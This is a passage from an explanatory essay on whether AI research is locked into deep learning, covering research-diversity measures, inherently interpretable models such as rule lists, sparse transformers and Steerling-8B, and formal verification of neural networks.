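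Neural networks also won by the standard everyone was already using, accuracy, so contest organizers did not need to like or understand them. A design whose main advantage is that people can check its reasoning could not win these contests unless it was also more accurate, or the contests began to score how easy a program is to check.

### How firm is deep learning's position?

Shah and colleagues argue that the current approach to AI will probably continue for the foreseeable future. They expect computing power, data and better algorithms to keep improving AI until at least 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. For comparison, the number of mobile phone users only doubled each year in the 1980s. They cite a study which found that a training run in 2030 could feasibly use 10,000 times as much computing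 power as OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

Their other reasons concern the difficulty of competing. The cost of training the most advanced systems rose by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2024, or about 1,100-fold in total. Companies have bought chips and trained staff for the current approach, and would lose much of that investment by switching. Shah and colleagues also know of no alternative, mature or nascent, that comes close to matching its progress.

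The investment figures are good evidence that deep learning will last, but, as with QWERTY, its survival would not prove its merit. The lack of mature rivals is equally ambiguous, because we would expect it if deep learning were the best design, but also if nobody had paid to develop the others. Google DeepMind has itself invested heavily in the current approach, though the paper acknowledges that it may have missed some alternatives and that science has often changed direction.

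The prediction is also easier to fulfil than it sounds, because Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly. They define it as using large amounts of computing and data for learning and search, with increasingly efficient algorithms, so a completely new kind of neural network would count as a continuation. Their examples of a different paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains.

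Some experts think a break from deep learning will be necessary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes researchers who thought that AI lacked common sense and an understanding of the physical world, and might need breakthroughs beyond deep learning to acquire them. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library, told Koch and Peterson that increasing scale had brought diminishing returns for years. Since then, AI has improved much faster than his comments suggested, largely through deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that computing power, data and algorithms could keep growing exponentially until about 2030, but that experts disagree about whether shortages of energy and good data will then force a fundamental change.

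Rising costs could weaken deep learning's position even if progress continues. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the more expensive training becomes, the more a company could gain from a cheaper approach, although they expect most investment to stay in deep learning. Rising costs would help a rival that does the same work for less money, but not one that is equally expensive and easier to check, unless customers or governments were willing to pay for that advantage.

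## Has AI research become narrower?

AI research has probably become narrower relative to its size. Since some point between 2012 and 2017, topics connected with deep learning have taken up a growing share of the literature. But the field has grown so fast that the number of papers on many less fashionable topics has risen too. Nobody has a good up-to-date count of how much AI research explores designs other than deep learning, which is the number that matters most for lock-in.

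### How to measure diversity

Thematic diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly papers divide among them, and disparity is how much the topics differ. A field with a hundred topics isn't very diverse if 95% of its papers are about one of them, or if all hundred are small variations on the same idea.

The Rao-Stirling index combines all three. If topic $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the papers, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$ on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated), the index is

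$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j.$$

The sum includes each pair of topics twice, once in each order, so $D$ is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Researchers often estimate the distance between two topics from how often they occur in the same paper.

Suppose a field has three topics: neural networks for images, neural networks for translation, and logical reasoning. The two neural network topics are close, at a distance of 0.2. Logic is 0.9 from images and 0.8 from translation. If each topic has a third of the papers, the index is 2 × 1/9 × (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8), or 0.42. The table compares this field with two whose papers are spread less evenly across the topics. The concentration column gives the chance that two random papers share a topic, which measures only balance.

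| Images | Translation | Logic | Concentration | Rao-Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The two uneven fields are equally concentrated, but the one dominated by neural networks is much less diverse because its two big topics are so similar. A third measure, Weitzman's, adds up the distances between topics along a family tree and ignores how many papers each topic has. It would give all three fields the same score, even if logic had only one paper.

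### When did the broadening stop?

Klinger and colleagues carried out the first large study of diversity in AI research. They used subject categories and vocabulary to pick out the AI papers up to August 2020 from 1.84 million papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before peer review. They then used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the contents into more than 550 topics.

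Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to new problems, and were flat from 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues found broadly similar results when they identified AI papers differently, used another topic model or sampled only 1,000 papers from each year, although some of these versions showed a decline at the end of the period. The evidence that AI research stopped getting broader is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became narrower.

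Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, put the turning point earlier. They sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the topics' shares were. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one topic has nearly everything. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose.

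Between 2012 and 2017, Klinger and colleagues found papers spreading out across topics, while Zhou and colleagues found them concentrating. The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference, because Klinger and colleagues also measured balance. The choice of papers might explain it, since their collection includes AI applications in other fields and Zhou and colleagues used only specialist AI journals and conferences. Research on AI itself could have been concentrating while its applications spread. The arXiv figures for earlier years are also less reliable, because 94% of the AI papers there date from after 2012 and the few earlier ones may not be typical of the field.

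### Companies and elite universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to papers with none. They repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers of each kind from the years after 2015, so that the larger group would not look more diverse because of its size. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations, language and faster chips, and did less work on medicine, ethics and methods outside deep learning.

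A few very large companies could produce this result on their own. Klinger and colleagues therefore compared 188 organizations between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how many papers each published. They made eighteen estimates of the effect of being a company. Only five are statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a *t*-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 1.96 or below −1.96. The published table marks all eighteen as significant, which contradicts the *t*-values it reports.

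Nine of the estimates have a further problem because they come from models that give each organization its own baseline. No organization changed from a university into a company, so that baseline should absorb any effect of being a company. Only two of the other nine estimates pass. Company research as a whole looks narrower, but there is little evidence that a typical company's research is narrower than that of a university that publishes as much.

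The organizations with the least diverse research for their size included elite universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as Google and Microsoft, although the individual estimates are imprecise. These universities also work closely with companies. About 60% of company papers had a university co-author, and company papers received around twice as many citations as others, so companies may influence what everyone else studies. The data can't confirm this influence, because companies and leading universities might be pursuing the same promising results. If elite universities are indeed narrow, neglected topics depend heavily on smaller universities, which can seldom afford large experiments.

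### Computer science papers are becoming more alike

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including about 440,000 in computer science. They counted the technical terms in each paper, rather than sorting papers into topics, and calculated the distance between random pairs. Two papers that use the same terms equally often have a distance of 0, and two with no terms in common have a distance of 1.

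The average distance between computer science papers fell almost in a straight line, by 0.016 over the decade. This small drop is not negligible, because random papers share so few terms that the average is always close to 1. If two papers used some terms equally often and had nothing else in common, a distance of 0.98 would mean that 4% of their terms matched, and a distance of 0.964 would mean that 7% did. Up to 2022, diversity fell about seven times as fast in computer science as in physics and twelve times as fast as in mathematics, where it hardly changed.

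Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can't have started this trend, because it was under way years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The fall has slowed slightly since then, though the evidence for the slowdown is borderline and rests on only three years of data.

Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the convergence to the growth of deep learning and generative AI. Among the most common terms in computer science, "deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st and "large language models" rose from outside the top thousand to 21st, while "data mining" fell from 85th to 239th. However, computer science could become more uniform just because AI makes up more of it, even if AI research itself stayed as diverse as before.

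Some of the convergence may also be in how people write. Biomedical papers seemed to be losing diversity too, but most of the decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about licences, funding and the like. They didn't filter the computer science papers this way, though those were also becoming more standardized. The share following one common seven-section layout rose from 1% to 19%. The name of a leading AI conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), also rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms, presumably because so many papers cite work published there.

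### The surge in language models

Conference papers give a clearer view of AI itself. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" up to 2022. Dividing their counts by the total number of papers shows how much of the field the topic took over:

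| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Share | All other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 4% | over 8,390 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% | 16,080 |

In three years, the share of papers about language models rose from less than one in 25 to nearly one in five, but the number of papers on other topics almost doubled. The true share is probably higher, since the keywords miss papers that use a language model without making it a main theme.

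The effect differed between conferences. At ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, the five largest topics took a growing share of papers. The number of papers on several older problems, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intends, levelled off or fell. Machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. One reason may be that a single language model can now do many tasks that once needed separate programs. If so, some of the lost variety was no longer useful. At NeurIPS, which covers a wider range of subjects, older topics lost share, but researchers kept publishing large numbers of papers on them.

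### Are the older topics really shrinking?

In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a citation study of 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning to look for topics that declined between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. The five topics that fell most were all in machine learning. Papers on classical statistical inference fell to 51% of their earlier number, and papers on the theory of fairness fell to 58%. Others fell less, including the training of very deep networks (85%) and learning on graphs (88%). The declining topics therefore include parts of deep learning as well as alternatives to it.

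Muntakim and colleagues describe these as absolute declines, but they aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per field each year, regardless of how many were published. Their machine learning papers all came from NeurIPS, which by Khanbayov and Kurban's figures published about 76% more papers in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. If the samples from the two periods were about the same size, adjusting for that growth suggests that the number of papers on classical inference fell by roughly a tenth, while the other four topics held steady or grew more slowly than the conference did.

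Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded decisions instead of by trial and error, also shows the difference between a topic's share of papers and its number of papers. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on it peaked at 1.6 times the 2022 level. The five conferences together published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the topic's share had fallen by at least a quarter, even though its number of papers had at one point risen.

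Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, studied 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report rapid growth in research on language models and AI safety, and flat or falling numbers for machine translation and graph neural networks. But their collection shrank from 25,538 papers in 2024 to 18,145 in 2025, while Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences grew by more than a third, so some of the apparent declines may be due to missing papers. Khanbayov and Kurban found that work on graph neural networks was still growing.

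### Topics are not designs

None of these studies directly measures the diversity of designs. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the declining topics included the multilayer perceptron, an early type of neural network that led the field in the early 1990s. Convolutional networks, which are also neural networks, were among the topics that grew. In a topic count, this appears as one subject replacing another, although both belong to the same dominant design.

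Labels can also make the field look narrower than it is. "Language model" covers research on very different questions, including how the models reason, whether they are safe and what happens inside them. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 100 papers in 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedures a trained network follows, up from 13 in 2023. In their count, papers on state space models, networks that process long texts with less computation than transformers, rose from 3 to 42 over the same period. Research within deep learning is therefore varied, and some of it concerns properties that people worry the dominant design lacks.

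Researchers need to count papers by method to find out whether rival designs are disappearing, and several have tried, with partial results. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, found that deep learning terms surged at two major conferences after 2012 and that traditional methods became less popular at one of them, but their data stop in 2018. Rival approaches held steady in number in Koch and Peterson's counts, which also stop in 2018.

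Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, come closest to an up-to-date count. They searched for 255 techniques in the titles and summaries of 4.9 million papers from 1990 to 2025. After 2015, deep learning gained share in nearly every field, while fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms, two older approaches to AI, lost it. But the papers come from all the sciences, and only 28% are in computer science, so the figures mostly show which tools scientists use and not which designs AI researchers are developing. (AI-based papers in other sciences also cluster on fewer topics, according to *When AI Meets Science* (2026).)

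Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic, so this rival to deep learning is also partly a form of it. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found only ten papers on such systems in ten years at two of the main general AI conferences, one of which accepted 592 papers in 2020 alone. The search may have missed work that used other names. A later survey, *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), found that the number of studies had kept growing since 2016, though it rated most of the significant ones low or medium-low for how easily people could understand them.

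All these counts also leave out research that companies don't publish. Klinger and colleagues expected this research to be mostly applied, and thought that including it would make AI research look even narrower. That is a reasonable guess, but a company that had found a promising rival to deep learning would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

A falling share of research makes it harder for a design to catch up, but whether the skills behind it survive depends more on how many researchers still work on it. A design with 200 active researchers could probably survive a fall in its share from 5% to 1%, while one with five might disappear when they retire. Klinger and colleagues suggest estimating the level of activity below which a research topic can't sustain itself. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, but it would be more useful than another diversity index for judging whether lock-in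 is permanent.

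## Can inherently interpretable models match deep learning?

Inherently interpretable models often come close to deep learning on tables of data, but nobody has built one with the general abilities of a leading language model. People can follow how an inherently interpretable model reaches its outputs without a separate explanation added afterwards. Designing a model this way can reduce its accuracy or require more computing. For language models, the size of this penalty depends heavily on how much of the model people want to understand. One method makes a model about 4% larger, while another needs up to a thousand times as much computing.

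### What interpretable models look like

The simplest kind is a rule list. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
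3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model. A program called CORELS learned it from data by looking for the list that minimizes

$$\text{share of cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one in under a minute. Anyone can then read the list and object, for example, that it predicts a man with no record will offend if he is 20 but not if he is 21.

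Another of Rudin's examples is a scoring system, which adds up points. It gives up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of $s$ points means a risk of $1/(1+e^{1-s})$, which is 27% for a score of 0, 50% for 1 and 73% for 2. Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand.

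An additive model scores each feature with a curve instead of a fixed number of points. To predict whether a borrower will default, it might add a value from an income curve to a value from a curve for existing debt. People can inspect each curve separately. The explainable boosting machine, a popular model of this kind, can also include a few terms for pairs of features.

Inherently interpretable models need inputs that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not. For images and text, researchers have therefore developed concept bottleneck models. A neural network estimates how strongly named concepts, such as "striped wings", are present, and a simple formula turns those estimates into a prediction. People can follow the formula but not how the network produces the estimates.

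### The case against explaining afterwards

Many organizations use an opaque model and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin thinks this is a mistake when the stakes are high. If the simpler model always gave the same answers, the opaque one would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the simpler model misdescribes the opaque one in the other 10% of cases. Even when they agree, they may reach their answers in different ways.

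Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Her reply shows that the journalists could not tell from their model how COMPAS works, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

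COMPAS also has more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. The rule list above, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, had similar prediction error rates to COMPAS in Broward County.

This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS but a weak one about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Two of Rudin's other cases are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead, and found no difference in performance between additive and opaque models. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a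 fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the researchers find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin had not found any high-stakes decision that required an opaque model. But most of the projects she based this on used tables of meaningful data, in fields such as medicine, criminal justice and finance.

### When a simple model probably exists

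Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people describe the same crimes differently. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines it as every model whose error on the training data is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and $\theta$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time. The Rashomon ratio, $R$, is the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set.

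If many models are almost equally accurate, one of them is probably simple. Suppose $m$ simple models are scattered at random among the complex ones. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is roughly

$$1-(1-R)^m.$$

If one model in a hundred is accurate enough, 459 simple models have a 99% chance of including a good one. If only one in a million is, the chance falls to about 0.05%.

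The argument therefore requires a large Rashomon set and simple models that are well spread out. Semenova and colleagues admit that real simple models are not a random sample. They prove a similar result under more realistic conditions: every good complex model has a simple one close to it, and small changes to a model change its error only slightly. These conditions are usually hard to check in practice.

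The theorem also doesn't fully support Rudin's conclusion because, in the random-sampling version, "simpler" means only that a model belongs to a smaller collection. Five hundred randomly chosen neural networks would count as a simple collection, even though a person might not be able to understand any of them.

Researchers can still infer that the Rashomon set is probably large if very different algorithms do about equally well on a dataset. Semenova and colleagues also tested models of increasing complexity on 52 datasets. In every case the error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. Moderately complex models were therefore enough, but these experiments compared smaller decision trees and polynomials with larger ones, not with deep learning.

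Noise in the outcomes helps simple models match complicated ones. Whether someone is arrested again, for example, depends on many things the data don't include, so a complicated model can find little that a simple one misses. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noisier outcomes lead to larger Rashomon ratios. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses this to explain why copying an opaque model is harder than replacing it. The opaque model's outputs contain no noise, so a simple copy has to reproduce all its quirks, whereas a simple model trained on the real outcomes does not. Noise isn't always necessary, though, since almost any method can recognize the clean handwritten digits in a well-known test collection.

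Language modeling fails a different part of the condition. The next word is often uncertain, but no known collection of rule lists or scoring systems performs nearly as well as a good language model. A large Rashomon set of neural networks doesn't help if none of them is near an interpretable model.

### Tables: small gaps, but a new leader

Neural networks had no clear advantage on tabular data until recently. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that rates models by Elo score, as in chess. In one of its results tables, the best neural network scored 1,569 and the best boosted decision tree model scored 1,532, which implies that the neural network would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Boosted trees are also hard to interpret, because they add up the outputs of many trees.

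The gap has since widened. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a transformer for tables, one version of which uses extra computation on each problem. On TabArena's 51 datasets, that version scored more than 200 Elo points above every model outside the TabPFN family, including the explainable boosting machine and linear models. With that lead, we would expect it to win at least 76% of comparisons with any of them.

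However, Elo points count wins and not their size. A model that was 0.1% more accurate on every dataset would win every time. To see the size of the gap we need a measure such as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports it for an improved version of TabPFN, two kinds of boosted trees (CatBoost and XGBoost) and logistic regression, which is a weighted sum that people can read if it has few inputs. Three of the datasets were:

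| Dataset | TabPFN | CatBoost | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.886 | 0.830 | 0.773 | 0.852 |
| Newton hema | 0.976 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Wine | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the breast cancer dataset, the oldest and simplest method scored 0.034 lower than TabPFN but beat both kinds of boosted trees. On the other two datasets, it scored perfectly. These results show that a model can be interpretable without losing performance, but three of 95 datasets are too few to show how often this happens.

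Whether a small gap in accuracy matters depends on the decision. A bank might accept a slightly less accurate model that its staff can check. A hospital would have to weigh the extra mistakes against the faults that doctors could spot in a readable model, and no benchmark score includes those faults.

### Images: comparing parts of a picture

Rudin's example for images is a neural network that recognizes birds by comparing them with training pictures. During training, an extra layer picks out typical parts, or prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adds up the evidence for each species. It then displays the comparison it used to identify the bird, rather than an explanation produced afterwards.

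Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, although they were harder to train. The result is several years old and may not hold for today's much stronger image models. The networks are also only partly interpretable. Someone can see that the network matched two throats, but a neural network computes the similarity, which may be based on the lighting.

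Concept bottlenecks have a related fault called leakage. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a value labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model's arithmetic would be correct, but anyone who trusted the label would misunderstand the prediction.

### Language: removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a language model readable throughout. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread one idea over many units.

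The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead froze the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance collapsed, so the network was relying on the circuit.

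One circuit determines whether a piece of text is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. Near the start of the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component with access to the earlier text uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The network then outputs the matching mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

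A second circuit judges how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting the mistake in advance is much better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible explanation of a correct answer would be.

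But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best models. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved ability and interpretability, but nobody has yet kept such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers fully examined only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

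A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This strengthens the case that sparse models are interpretable, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

### Language: labelling the last step

The company Guide Labs chose a much cheaper method for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that it announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026). An ordinary language model summarizes the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$, and turns this directly into a score for each possible word. Steerling first splits the list into three parts:

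$$h = k + u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k$ is a weighted sum of 33,732 labeled concepts, $u$ is a weighted sum of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The next step only multiplies and adds, so it is possible to calculate each concept's exact contribution to a word's score. When someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the leading concepts included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

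The extra components make up 4% of the model. On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, ahead of two open models of similar size, LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%). Four others scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. Guide Labs points out that all six used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training as Steerling did. It also attributes some of Steerling's early weaknesses to training choices unrelated to interpretability, such as using too little mathematics and code. The difference in scores is therefore a poor estimate of how much interpretability lowers performance.

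A better estimate would come from training the same network with and without the concepts. Guide Labs did this with small models and concluded that the performance penalty is a "small, fixed scaling offset" that does not grow with size. But Steerling used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these runs, and there was no ordinary version at full size to compare it with. The fitted curves are also hard to take literally, since they imply that with unlimited computing the interpretable models would predict text better than the ordinary ones. Guide Labs warns that its smallest interpretable models did unusually badly, which makes the improvement at larger scales look faster.

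One experiment does suggest that interpretability can reduce a model's ability. When Guide Labs removed $\varepsilon$ from small models, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, the models lost enough ability that the company decided to keep $\varepsilon$.

The results of interpretability tests are also mixed. Concepts account for about 88% of the strength of Steerling's word scores, but this figure includes unnamed concepts as well as labelled ones. An AI judge gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 for how well the words most associated with each labelled concept fit its name. In a more direct test, Guide Labs strengthened a chosen concept and checked whether the text changed to match. The final model scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept, compared with 0.03 for an earlier version without this intervention. But before Guide Labs trained the model specifically to respond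 to the intervention, roughly a third of the concepts could not be activated at any strength.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Steerling-8B* worries that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The concepts do affect Steerling's output, since its word scores are partly calculated from them. The more serious problem is that the network before this last step is as opaque as any other. We may learn that the concept "Risk and Danger" raised a word's score without learning why the model detected a risk. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

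### Rivals to deep learning or versions of it?

The prototype network, the sparse transformers and Steerling are forms of deep learning. Only models such as rule lists, scoring systems and explainable boosting machines are alternatives to deep learning, and they do narrow tasks. For general abilities, the choice may be between kinds of deep learning.

Engineers may be able to make deep learning models interpretable by adding a layer or removing connections, which weakens the property objection to the completion conjecture.

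Lock-in could still occur within deep learning. Computer chips and software are much better at multiplying full grids of numbers than grids that are mostly zeros, so sparse transformers have a similar disadvantage to capsule networks. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could make sparse networks considerably more efficient, but they think fundamental constraints will keep them less efficient than ordinary ones. Steerling avoids most of this problem because it leaves the main network unchanged, but it explains less for the same reason.

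Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, much as rotary converters joined AC and DC networks. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to print the other mark. The method worked less well on a second task. If such bridges became reliable, companies could keep their efficient models and use sparse ones to study particular behaviour, such as deception. They would then have less reason to switch to models that are interpretable throughout.

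### Does general ability have a readable form?

Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable language models do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A model that can discuss law, repair software and translate poetry has to store far more detail than a short list of rules could hold. Even if people could understand each circuit in such a model, there might be too many to read. If each circuit took a researcher one day, a million circuits would take 4,000 years of work, so people would have to rely on other AI systems to read most of them.

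A model can be useful to a reader without being short. An encyclopedia is too long to hold in mind, but a reader can look up one article and check it. Rudin similarly notes that a set of logical rules can be very large while the explanation of each prediction stays small. This works only if the parts are fairly independent. If every answer depends a little on millions of weights, a reader has no small part to check. The sparse circuits suggest that training can separate some simple skills, but the more complex tasks relied on units that were also used for other tasks.

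Defenders of interpretable models can reply that few people have tried to build them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try. Rudin adds that researchers' training covers deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that companies find it hard to charge for a model simple enough to print on a card. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $320,000 at $2 an hour, while the largest technology companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI research.

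Low spending on interpretable models leaves open whether they can match deep learning, but it is not evidence that a readable general model exists. Governments paid for decades of work on symbolic AI, whose programs people could read, and that work never produced general abilities. Low spending is a more convincing explanation for the lack of results from methods that learn from data and are readable by design, because researchers have only recently begun to try these on language models. The most useful next experiment would be to train a large interpretable model and a comparable conventional one with the same data and computing power, then ask people to predict where each will fail.

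## Can AI systems built for verification compete?

No AI system built for formal verification has anything like the general abilities of a leading language model. But language models can now write programs and mathematical proofs that a much simpler program can check. For some tasks, that check gives people the assurance they wanted from a verifiable design.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated specification. In AI, people use the term for three projects: proving properties of a trained neural network, building a system around a mathematical model of its surroundings, and checking the outputs of an opaque model.

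### What a proof guarantees

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026), a test of AI programming, gives a small specification for a bank's software: if an account doesn't exist yet, its balance right after the bank creates it is zero. Suppose a program keeps a list of accounts and balances. It creates an account by adding it to the top of the list with a balance of 0, and finds a balance by reading down from the top and returning the number beside the first match.

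The proof is short. A newly created account is the first entry in the list, so a search for it stops there and returns zero. This holds for every possible account and list, whereas a tester could try a million cases and still miss one that fails. Proof checkers such as Lean confirm that each step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The guarantee covers only what is in the specification. A program that deleted everyone else's account before adding the new one would also meet the specification. To rule that out, someone has to think of a second requirement, that creating an account leaves the other balances unchanged.

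### Proving properties of trained networks

The specification for a neural network usually requires the output to stay within certain limits whenever the input is within certain limits. There are far too many inputs to test individually, so verification tools calculate bounds on the output instead.

Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

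Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes ranges through the network one unit at a time. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove what we want, because it allows $a$ and $b$ to both be 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps track of the shared input. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $a$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $b$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the property.

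If the linear bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. When $x$ is at least 0, $b$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1, and the other case works the same way. For networks like this one, splitting always gives an answer eventually. But each hidden unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about a quadrillion cases.

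The best tools in the field's annual competition combine these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one set of problems more fully. It concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs.

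The 94% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly a third of the problems involve networks with about 4,000 parameters, and some of the problems for the largest network allow only one pixel of an image to change. Even the largest network is tiny by current standards. Steerling-8B, a small language model, is 58 times larger.

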